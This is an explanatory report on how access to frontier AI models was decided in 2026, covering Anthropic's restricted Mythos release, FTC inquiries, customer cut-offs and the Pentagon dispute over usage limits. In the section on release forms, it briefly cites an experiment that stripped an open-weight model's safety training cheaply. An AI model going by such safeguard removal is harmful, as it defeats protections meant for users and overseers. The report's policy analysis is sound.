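# Who decides access to advanced AI systems, and what governments can see of those decisions

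## How access and usage terms are set, and what governments can ordinarily see

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at a given time. A small number of companies develop them, and each of these providers sets the access rights and usage terms for its own models. Access rights determine who may use a model, in which version, through which channel and for how long. Usage terms determine what permitted users may do with it. Most customers never notice these decisions, because they simply open an account, accept the terms and pay. In 2026 the decisions became a public matter. Providers withheld some of their strongest models from general sale and offered them only to users whom they or a government had selected or verified, a practice known as restricted release. The US government began to take part in the selection.

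Suppose an American hospital group and a large British bank both ask for Claude Mythos, a model that finds and exploits software flaws. Both run old software that criminals would like to break into. The model's developer, the US company Anthropic, offers it only to selected organisations. Of the two applicants, only the hospital group gets the model.

The pair is invented but resembles real events. In spring 2026 a Florida hospital executive complained in Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems push to be 'at the table' on Anthropic's Mythos* that healthcare appeared to be missing from the list of partners. On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) lists healthcare among the added industries but does not name the organisations, so some or all of the healthcare entrants may be firms that write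 hospital software. In mid-July the big British lenders still had no date for access, while the UK operations of some US lenders already had the model, according to Cyprus Mail's *UK banks face cybersecurity risks amid restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

A request passes through several decisions, which different people make at different times. The bank can fail at one that the hospital passes without noticing, so the hospital can get access when the bank does not, even if nobody preferred the hospital.

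### From a request to an answer

Anthropic made the first of these decisions before anyone applied, when it chose the form of release. A provider can publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone with enough hardware run a copy. If Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos, the bank would not have needed to ask for access. A provider can also keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests through an API (application programming interface), which may be open to everyone who signs up or only to selected users. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) notes that a provider hosting a model can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, cut off a user, repair the safeguards and withdraw the model. The provider loses all of these powers over any copy of the weights that someone downloads. The paper cites an experiment in which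 researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model, for under $200 of computing.

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) described an alternative to handing out AI software, in which the developer lets users interact with a system at arm's length. The developer must restrict how people use the system and stop them getting round the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Shevlane thought cloud services were the best place to do both. A year later, in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) set out six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or API, downloadable, and fully open. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) used the same gradient to argue that the choice between open and closed is a false dichotomy. The restricted releases of 2026 combine two of Solaiman's levels, staged release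 and API access. As Toh and Jain point out, though, the gradient covers what a developer ships and through which interface. It does not cover who may use the system, which is the question that matters to the hospital and the bank.

Access depends partly on a customer's country and ownership. Anthropic's terms of service already barred use from certain regions, including China. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), the company extended the bar to any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a region, wherever the organisation operates. The rule also applies to customers who buy through a third-party cloud service, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*. It would exclude a London bank with a Chinese majority owner, but not an ordinary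 British bank. A British address cannot have been the whole obstacle either, since US lenders had the model in their UK operations.

Access can also depend on a user's nationality or location. In June 2026 the US government wanted Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff, according to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026). Two weeks later the government allowed access for a group of approved organisations, including their non-US employees, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic gets US approval to bring back Claude Mythos 5*. Customers also set their own restrictions, so access can differ between offices of the same company. JPMorganChase, an early Mythos partner, blocked its Hong Kong staff from using Claude in June,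 after Goldman Sachs made a similar move in April, according to *JPMorganChase blocks Hong Kong staff from using Claude* (Crosman, 2026).

Anthropic selects who gets access to Mythos, and being eligible to buy Claude is not enough. In its June announcement, the company explained its choices on the grounds that a successful attack on a partner's code could be catastrophic, and it estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet security requirements before starting. These grounds favour organisations that maintain software many others depend on, so the supplier of a hospital's patient-record system would be a stronger candidate than the hospital itself. A large bank would also seem to be a strong candidate, which makes the British case harder to explain from the published grounds alone.

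Usage terms come next, and they have a public part and a private part. Anthropic publishes a usage policy and separate terms of service for commercial and consumer customers, so anyone can read the general rules, and a change to them can come with an explanation, as the ownership rule did. Individual contracts are another matter. The first Mythos partners signed agreements with confidentiality clauses, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, asked Anthropic to reconsider them. Anthropic's spokesperson told The Wall Street Journal in May 2026 that partners had asked for the protections at the outset, and the company loosened them so that partners could pass on what they found, according to Becker’s Hospital Review's *Anthropic allows Mythos users to share cyber threats*. For a hospital outside the programme this private clause may have mattered more than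 anything in the public policy, since it affected whether a partner could warn the hospital about a flaw in software they both used. (Anthropic's quarrel with the US administration over military use is also a quarrel about usage terms.)

An account of who has access to a model is of little use unless it also gives the version, because two customers with the same underlying model may be able to do different things with it. Anthropic built both Mythos 5, the successor to the first Mythos, and Fable 5, which is intended for general use, on one underlying model. *US clears limited return of Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that Anthropic lifted some of the safeguards in Mythos 5 for vetted cyber-defence work. *Anthropic is restoring Fable 5, but questions linger* (Crosman, 2026) reports that requests that trigger Fable 5's security controls fall back to an older model,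 Opus 4.8. A bank with Fable 5 but not Mythos 5 can therefore use the underlying model for most purposes, but not for some of the work the bank wanted it for.

Finally, access can end. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for every customer after the government's order. Later that month the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed Mythos 5 back for what he called trusted partners, reportedly more than 100 US institutions. Contracts offer customers little protection in such a case. *Building Resilience In The Age Of Export-Controlled AI*, an opinion piece by two Indian lawyers, Viswanathan and Wadehra, says that agreements with frontier developers would typically make an exception for a direct regulatory order, and that a provider could also restrict an identified group of customers without any order. The piece is not based on a survey of contracts, but it fits what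 happened in June.

A hospital that is granted access to a model may still be unable to use it. *After the Award* (2026), a study of how academic and nonprofit researchers obtain frontier models, describes an "authorization gap" between an award and its use. Programmes count seats, credits and accounts, but an institution may be unable to clear a seat for the intended group, activate the credits, or use the account with the data the work needs. The same problem applies to hospitals, where procurement already takes longer than elsewhere because vendors must sign agreements before they handle patient information, as the executive who wanted healthcare included has said. A provider's count of admitted organisations is therefore an upper limit on the number that can use the model.

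### Who decides inside a provider

Little has been published on whether the bank's request went to a sales team, a safety committee, an executive or the board. Wang (2026) reports in *Final Authority in AI Governance* that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for severe risks, provides for capability thresholds, risk reports, executive approvals and, in some cases, external review. These procedures concern whether a model is safe enough to deploy and with what protection, not whether one applicant in London gets an account, and there is no reason to assume that the same people make both decisions. Anthropic's June announcement described the selection in the first person plural throughout and gave the grounds for it, but did not name any person, team or committee that had applied them.

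That answer would not meet the standard in *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026). The paper asks who inside an organisation can stop a decision and who answers for letting it through. It requires a named person with defined authority, a date, a number that somebody else can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested (or an admission that nobody has). The paper is about training and deploying dangerous systems, where the ability to stop is what matters. In decisions about who gets access, the consequential act is often the refusal, so the bank would want to know who can say yes and who answers for saying no.

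Wang's complaint is more basic. The provider knows its model best, but it does not know the regulatory duties, contracts and internal approvals of every organisation that uses the model, and it does not bear most of the consequences there. He calls this "authority without consequence". He concludes that providers should keep strong authority over dangerous capabilities, while a hospital or bank should have the last word on particular actions within its own business. That seems right, but it does not help an applicant that never gets access, because Wang leaves that decision with the provider.

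### Seeing a decision and being able to change it

Government visibility means a public body's ability to learn the rule, the decision, the reasons and the people responsible. It does not imply any power to change the outcome. Control is broader. Rosenbacke and colleagues define it as the capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or interrupt it while that can still make a difference, with accountability if they fail to act. People often confuse the two, which causes much of the argument over access to AI. A provider may resist a reporting duty because it fears that whoever reads the reports will start giving orders, and legislators may demand information because they believe that having it gives them some control.

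A government can test a model thoroughly and still know almost nothing about how access to it is decided. The UK AI Security Institute had tested Mythos and found that it could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, as reported in TechTarget's *Health-ISAC*. But about six weeks after Mythos first caused alarm, British banks were still waiting for access. Andrew Bailey, who is governor of the Bank of England and heads the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, said that Anthropic was willing to share the model on trial but that the matter had been caught up in a process with the US administration. Asked in effect why one company's process differed from another's, he said he could not explain it, according to iTnews' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model*.

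Different parts of a government see different amounts. Executive agencies see more when they are party to a decision. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department saw a great deal because it was in daily talks with Anthropic about lifting the block, while a foreign central bank had to ask. Legislators ordinarily learn of a private decision from the press or from a complaint. They can then write letters and hold hearings, and in many countries their committees can compel documents. Gottheimer's request about the confidentiality clauses is a mild example. He had no power to rewrite a contract, but he knew enough to object to one. The clause then changed, though this does not prove that his request was the cause.

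Courts can order a party to produce documents and can bind it with a judgment, but they see nothing until somebody sues, and then only what bears on the claim. A customer whom a provider cuts off has a contract to sue on, but a rejected applicant usually has none, so refusals are the decisions least likely to come before a judge.

The public sees what providers choose to publish and what leaks. In April 2026 Anthropic had publicly acknowledged only one bank, JPMorgan Chase, as having Mythos. Bank of America had also been in the programme from the start and had tested the model internally, according to an unnamed source in Antena 3's *Băncile europene ar putea primi acces la Mythos, modelul AI al Anthropic*, so a list of the better-protected banks based on Anthropic's public statements would have been incomplete. Lutnick's letter became public through the news site Semafor and Reuters.

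Governments that want to close these gaps would know whom to ask. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that because only a few firms build frontier systems, their work is relatively legible to the law without a large new bureaucracy. He also warns against expecting absolute control from any form of governance, and hopes for "a modicum of order". Keeping a record of access decisions at perhaps half a dozen companies is well within that aim, at least administratively.

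### Five questions

The same five questions can be put to any access decision, whoever took it. For the British bank, as things stood in July 2026, the answers were poor:

1. *Who decided?* Anthropic, the US administration, or both. Bailey blamed the political process. Anthropic said it had begun to supply Mythos 5 to organisations outside the United States and was coordinating further access with the US government.
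2. *Under what written rule?* Anthropic had published general grounds for selection. The administration had not publicly explained how it approved organisations when Mythos 5 returned in June.
3. *Who in government could see the decision, and when?* The Commerce Department was involved by June at the latest. The Bank of England knew of the delay while it was going on, but not the reasons for it.
4. *What could the public see?* Interviews, company statements and an incomplete set of names.
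5. *Who could contest it?* Anthropic's announcement of June mentions no appeal. The remedies that British advisers proposed were to build domestic models, to buy from other countries such as France and China, and to bring AI companies under financial regulation as critical suppliers. The first two are ways of living with a refusal, and the third would take time.

The third question includes "when" because an authority can argue about a refusal if it hears of it beforehand, but can only write a report if it hears a year later.

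### Reasons for disclosure, and reasons against

Decisions about access matter most plainly because they make security unequal. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), the first version of Mythos solved 73% of a set of expert-level hacking exercises that no model could solve a year earlier, and selected firms had it before others could get anything comparable. Anthropic counted more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws that its partners had found by early June. Outsiders benefit when a partner repairs software they also use, but not when the flaws are in code that only they run, and a bank may have a lot of such code. The advantage is temporary, though its length is uncertain. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. In the meantime, the early users patch their software while the rest wait for access.

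Holding a model back from everyone would not be neutral either. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that releasing model weights can narrow the gap between rich and poor actors while raising the total amount of dangerous capability in the world. It recommends that a release memorandum list the classes of actor affected, estimate each one's chances of access with and without the restriction, and state what would reopen the decision. A similar memorandum would suit a restricted release, since it would at least require the provider to record that British banks were among those left waiting for access.

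Access also affects competition. JPMorgan and the British lenders are rivals as well as targets of hackers, and Joachim Nagel, the president of the German central bank, called for all institutions to have Mythos partly so that they could compete on equal terms. Political favouritism is a related worry when a government helps choose who gets access. When the US administration approved its 100-odd organisations, John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, objected that "no one knows how these companies are picked", according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations*. He offered no evidence of favouritism, but complained that without published criteria nobody could show whether it had occurred.

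The concentration of power underlies both, and Solaiman had already described it in 2023 as in tension with reducing risk. Every step towards the closed end of the gradient makes misuse harder, but also leaves more of the decision about access with the company that holds the weights and the government that can give it orders.

One serious argument against disclosure is security. In its bulletin on Mythos, the Health Information Sharing and Analysis Center, through which healthcare organisations warn each other of threats, cautioned against a repeat of what happened with Cobalt Strike, a legitimate tool for simulating attacks that criminals have used against hospitals since 2012. The model could leak if access widened too soon, so the healthcare sector had reason to want access limited even though it wanted access itself. Publishing information about access also carries risks. Thieves could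 use a list of organisations that hold Mythos to decide where to try to steal it, and attackers could use a list of those refused to find organisations whose defences may be behind. Very precise selection criteria would also make it easier for impostors to qualify.

Customers have their own reasons for wanting secrecy. Anthropic says the partners asked for the confidentiality clauses, and a hospital would understandably not want to announce that it was searching its systems for security flaws. Prices, volumes and negotiated terms are ordinary trade secrets. A company is also normally free to choose its customers, within the limits of competition and discrimination law, without explaining itself to those it turns away. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, relied on something like this freedom when he said of the June approvals that he did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the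 idea of the government picking the customers". A provider may reasonably fear that a duty to report its choices would be the first step towards the government making them.

Most of these objections apply to publication, and much less to a confidential record that a public body can read. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that, for decisions about dangerous systems, a supervisor should read the full record and the public should read a summary. The contents may be kept secret, but never the fact that a record exists. They add that a record by itself makes someone answerable, but accountability begins only when the answer can have consequences. This arrangement deals fairly well with concerns about trade secrets, privacy and attackers. It does less to address the fear of political favour, because the confidential reader would probably sit in the executive branch, which is the branch people suspect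 of granting favours. Coleman would have learned nothing from a record that only the Commerce Department could read. To address that fear, the reader has to be someone not involved in the decision, such as a legislative committee, a court or an independent inspector.

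## Commercial partnerships and customer cut-offs: what competition authorities can learn

A competition authority is fairly well placed to examine how AI providers decide who gets access. It is not a party to agreements between a provider and its customers, it can compel companies to hand over documents, and it is used to handling trade secrets. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces both competition and consumer protection law, used its powers to study the deals between two leading AI developers and the cloud companies that finance them.

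Deals of this kind go back at least to September 2020, when Microsoft announced an exclusive licence to GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model. Other customers could still send requests to GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, but only Microsoft could access the underlying model and build it into its products. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before. The two companies announced the licence in blog posts and did not publish the contract.

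### The orders of January 2024

By the end of 2023 the sums were much larger. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a report by the agency's technology staff, puts the publicly reported investments at $13.75 billion from Microsoft in OpenAI, $8 billion from Amazon in Anthropic and $2.55 billion from Google in Anthropic. Press releases and news reports left gaps in what the staff knew about the terms, so the commissioners voted in January 2024 to use section 6(b) of the FTC Act. That section lets the agency, even without a law-enforcement purpose, require a company to answer written questions about its business, practices and relations with other companies.

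The FTC sent the orders to Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Akin Gump's *FTC Launches Inquiry into Generative AI Investments and Partnerships* (2024). Each company had 45 days from service to reply, under the FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2024). The agency asked for the agreements and the documents explaining their purpose. It also asked about the deals' practical effects, including on decisions about new products and rights of oversight. Finally, it asked about the effect on competition, the supply of inputs such as computing, and anything the companies had already told other governments.

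The staff found that the cloud companies had received a financial stake and, to varying degrees, intellectual property related to their partners' leading models. In some cases they could also build the models into their own products or sell them on their own platforms. Amazon, Microsoft and Google each run a service on which business customers choose among models from several developers, so a hospital or bank can buy a frontier model from its cloud supplier without dealing with the developer. If the developer has promised exclusivity to one cloud company, customers of the others may have to change suppliers or do without the model.

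As part of the exchange, the developers also got discounted computing, but they had to spend a large part of the investment on their investor's cloud services. The staff called this "circular spending" and noted that it could reduce the investor's potential losses. It could also make it harder for a developer to leave, since exclusivity clauses and technical barriers raise the cost of moving to another cloud.

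The consultation rights are less clear. At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. The staff said companies had used these rights to different extents. The partnerships could also give a cloud company information about the developer's finances, its methods and its customers' usage. All three cloud companies build their own AI models, and the staff warned that they might use this information to develop competing products. A developer that depends on a cloud company for computing may have to show a rival how its customers use its models.

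### What stayed confidential, and what has changed

The phrase "at least one partnership" appears often in the published report because staff had to aggregate or anonymise the companies' submissions. In a cover letter, the FTC (2024) had promised to notify companies before disclosing material marked confidential. One redaction in the report covers the matter on which a partnership gave the cloud company input. Another covers what one company wrote internally about the possibility that a cloud company would buy its partner. The commissioners could presumably read all of this, while the public can learn that a type of clause exists but often not who agreed to it.

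More important for access, the study was about five companies' dealings with each other. The FTC did not ask, at least according to its summary of the requests, which customers had applied for a model and been refused, or why a provider had cut a customer off. It could have asked, but it had designed a narrow study to get answers quickly, and it wanted to know about the state of competition between the large companies.

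The partnerships have since changed enough that parts of the report are out of date. In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI announced that Microsoft would hold roughly 27% of a restructured OpenAI and keep rights to its models until 2032. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's purchases of computing, while OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The announcement also disclosed the nature of Microsoft's ownership, which FTC staff had been unable to find in any public source. A month later Microsoft said it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Microsoft was now financing both developers, so the partnerships no longer divided into the pairs the FTC had studied.

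### Three withdrawals that turned on ownership

In the partnerships, companies that owned part of a developer had better access to its models. A customer can also lose access because of who owns it. Apart from the shutdown that the US government ordered in June 2026, the best-known withdrawals of access in 2025 and 2026 all concerned who owned the customer or was about to acquire it.

Windsurf, which made an AI coding tool, lost most of its direct supply of Anthropic's Claude models in June 2025. Its chief executive, Varun Mohan, wrote on X that Anthropic had given less than five days' notice. News outlets had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told TechCrunch that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He added that Anthropic was short of computing capacity and preferred to reserve it for customers it expected to keep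 working with. Neither company described any appeal. The sale to OpenAI fell through in July. Another start-up, Cognition, then bought Windsurf and announced that Windsurf again had full access to the latest Claude models.

Kaplan's candour is useful because a competition authority investigating a refusal to supply usually has to work out whether the supplier wanted to hold back a rival. Kaplan more or less said that Anthropic did. That does not make the refusal unlawful, because US law leaves companies largely free to decide whom they deal with. The exceptions mostly concern dominant firms, and Anthropic could plausibly deny that it was one in 2025.

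Anthropic's bar on majority Chinese-owned companies, announced in September 2025, had a different justification. The company argued that Chinese law can compel firms to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, wherever their subsidiaries operate. It also feared that such firms would use Claude to develop their own models. The first reason is about national security and the second is at least partly about competition. The announcement set out no transition period or appeal. But customers could check their own share registers to see whether the 50% threshold applied to them. Neither Windsurf nor Cursor, the customer in the third case, had anything comparable to check.

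Cursor is also a tool for writing software, and it lets developers choose among models from several companies. SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* announced that the company intended to wind down its contract to supply Cursor, with a proposed shutoff date of 12 November. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service, given that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) explains that the admission concerned distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the output of another company's model.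 OpenAI did not accuse Cursor itself of anything.

OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice, which it described as the maximum the contract provided. A clause in that contract, which OpenAI had negotiated specially with Cursor, gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. The notice period covered only the models Cursor already had. OpenAI said it would not supply future models, including Astra, its forthcoming flagship, so part of the cut-off took effect at once. Individual developers could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor after November by paying OpenAI directly and entering their own API key. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026), such a key would work for chat and agent requests but not for autocomplete, background agents and several other features.

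OpenAI's notice mentions neither an appeal nor a regulator, but Cursor could negotiate. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, replied that his team was talking to OpenAI, whose models served about 5% of Cursor's traffic, and that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure" (The Indian Express, *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI's models*, 2026). That 5% share matters for any claim of harm to competition, as does Cursor's ability to offer its users other models. Anthropic promised more computing for Claude in Cursor the day the news broke.

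OpenAI extended Cursor's access instead of cutting it off on 12 November. According to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, it set no new end date. On 2 December OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX that keeps its models in the product, by then renamed Grok Build, and adds Astra (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). OpenAI said the agreement contained stronger protections on the use of its models and their output. The companies disclosed no financial terms, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

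This has at least two possible explanations. Perhaps OpenAI really did fear that SpaceX would distil its models, and the new protections resolved that. OpenAI credited technical progress by the two teams, which fits. Or the notice may have been a negotiating move, made while the contract still allowed it, by a company whose head had been fighting Musk in court. Clubic relays unconfirmed guesses from TechCrunch about commercial motives: OpenAI wanted revenue before going public, and SpaceX would like to rent data centres to OpenAI, as it reportedly does to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. The public evidence fits both explanations about equally well, and both could easily be true.

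An authority with compulsory powers could learn more. It could read the change-of-owner clause and check whether OpenAI has used it against other customers. It could also compare the protections agreed in December with those OpenAI had asked for in August. If SpaceX had offered the same terms at the start, the compliance argument would look weaker. The authority could also find out who at OpenAI made the decision, which is not in the notice. This would not require new legislation, because section 6(b) already covers a company's practices and its relations with other companies.

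### Why a study would probably come too late

Timing is the main difficulty. If the FTC had served orders on the day OpenAI gave notice, the answers would have been due on 12 October, a month before the proposed shutoff. But in the 2024 study, the five companies were still providing information in September, eight months after the orders, and the report appeared on 17 January 2025. The Cursor dispute lasted 96 days from notice to new agreement, and Windsurf had less than a week's notice.

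A year is quick for such a study. An earlier one that FTC staff mention, on acquisitions by five large technology companies, took about 19 months, from February 2020 to September 2021. It found 616 transactions that the companies had not been required to report under the merger rules, a pattern that no regulator could have assembled from press releases. A study of access decisions might similarly show that providers tend to cut off customers whom their rivals buy, though it would not help those customers.

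The statute mentions "annual or special" reports, so the FTC could in principle ask providers for a yearly account of the customers they had refused or cut off. The information would be up to twelve months old, but collecting it would not depend on someone at the agency noticing a particular dispute and deciding it was worth studying.

Whether the agency pursues such a thing depends on its leadership. The FTC released the 2025 report in the last days of the Biden administration, and Ferguson (2025) dissented in part in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*. Lawyers disagreed about what would follow. Squire Patton Boggs' *FTC Report on AI Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement* predicted that the new administration would look more closely at AI companies, since both Donald Trump and the Republican commissioners wanted tougher enforcement against large technology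 firms. By August 2025, Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) called the report's significance uncertain, because the administration's emphasis on AI innovation and American dominance seemed to be changing the agency's priorities. Ferguson later chaired the FTC and opened an inquiry into AI companies, but on a different subject.

### The inquiry confirmed in September 2026

On 30 September 2026 a senior FTC official confirmed an industry-wide investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers over the dangers their technology may pose to consumers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The agency had opened it in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, some time before the New York Post revealed it. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic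 and OpenAI* (2026) describes the subject as unfair or deceptive acts and potential harm to consumers, and an official told ABC that the agency could issue formal demands for information. NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs* also reports that the agency is seeking testimony from executives, but this is based on press reports of what the FTC was expected to do.

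No official has said that the inquiry covers access terms. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, distinguishes it from the 2024 study and says it focuses on consumer risks rather than the partnerships. The inquiry could still address access indirectly, for instance if a provider had misled paying customers about which model they would get or for how long. But that case would be about a broken promise, so it would not obviously cover a company that had never been promised a model, such as a bank on a waiting list.

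## The Pentagon and Anthropic: a dispute over permitted uses

A government department that buys a model already knows the usage terms because it signs them, whereas the FTC has to order companies to hand over their contracts. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, knew the limits Anthropic placed on its use of Claude models and objected to two of them. The dispute led to an order that every federal agency stop using Claude, and then to two lawsuits, which have so far had opposite results. Congress and the public learned about the terms mostly because of the dispute.

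### The contract and its limits

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out this history, most of it undisputed.

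Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon's work was looser than its policy for commercial customers. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon fires without a human decision.

Anthropic had no way to police either limit, because it could not see the Pentagon's prompts or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. A monitoring tool in Claude Gov scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores. If the Pentagon had broken the terms, the company would probably have found out from a newspaper or another contractor.

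The limits did not seem to trouble the Pentagon at first. While they were in force, its counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and gave it a Top Secret facility clearance.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. From December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

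On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, made the demand a general policy. In a memorandum on AI strategy, he instructed the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. An exception for Anthropic would now have gone against his written instructions.

Amodei defended the limits partly on engineering grounds. He did not think Claude was reliable enough to kill without supervision, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency may lawfully buy some commercial data about Americans, and people have had some protection because nobody had time to read it all. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

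Michael worried about who would have the final say during an operation. He later declared that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic may well have meant this as flexibility, but a military commander might have to make that call during combat.

Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive, speaking to another Pentagon supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Before the department took any action against Anthropic, Amodei told it that the company had no objection to that use. Urwin (2026), in *The Pentagon Has Officially Blacklisted Anthropic. Here’s Why*, says that the conflict reached a crisis point when it became known that the Pentagon had used Claude in the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro.

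### From ultimatum to ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel a company to supply what national defence needs. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

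Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, this barred a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude for its payroll.

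Michael completed a four-page memorandum afterwards, on 2 March, and the administrative record contains no other analysis of the risk. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received his letter on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Civilian agencies had already started removing them. The Office of Personnel Management had blocked Claude at once, and the Treasury and the State Department soon followed.

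### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The first, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, dates from 2010, when Congress was worried about attacks on the Pentagon's networks through a globalised technology industry. It lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems. The second, section 4713 of title 41, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). A company excluded under FASCSA can petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*. Anthropic therefore challenged the designations in two courts on 9 March.

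| | Section 3252 designation | FASCSA designation |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party may do | sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, "or otherwise subvert" a system | sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Northern District of California (Judge Lin) | D.C. Circuit (three judges) |
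| Interim ruling | Lin blocked it on 26 March | The judges left it in force on 8 April |
| Final ruling | Lin struck it down on 27 August | The judges upheld it, 2–1, on 25 September |

The California case also covered the posts by Trump and Hegseth, which went well beyond either statute. Section 3252 does not give the secretary power over what other agencies buy or what defence contractors do in their other business.

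### Judge Lin's rulings

Lin's preliminary injunction of 26 March restored the situation that existed before the posts. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully switching to another provider. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

On 27 August Lin granted summary judgment, a final decision that a judge can make without a trial when the parties do not dispute the facts that matter. Anthropic won on three main grounds.

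One was retaliation under the First Amendment. A company claiming retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from continuing, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can win if it proves that it would have done the same without the speech. Lin relied on the officials' words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael had written that the risk grew as the company became more hostile "through the press". The government replied that it would have made the same designation if Anthropic had refused silently. Lin did not believe this, partly because the same limits had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a risk.

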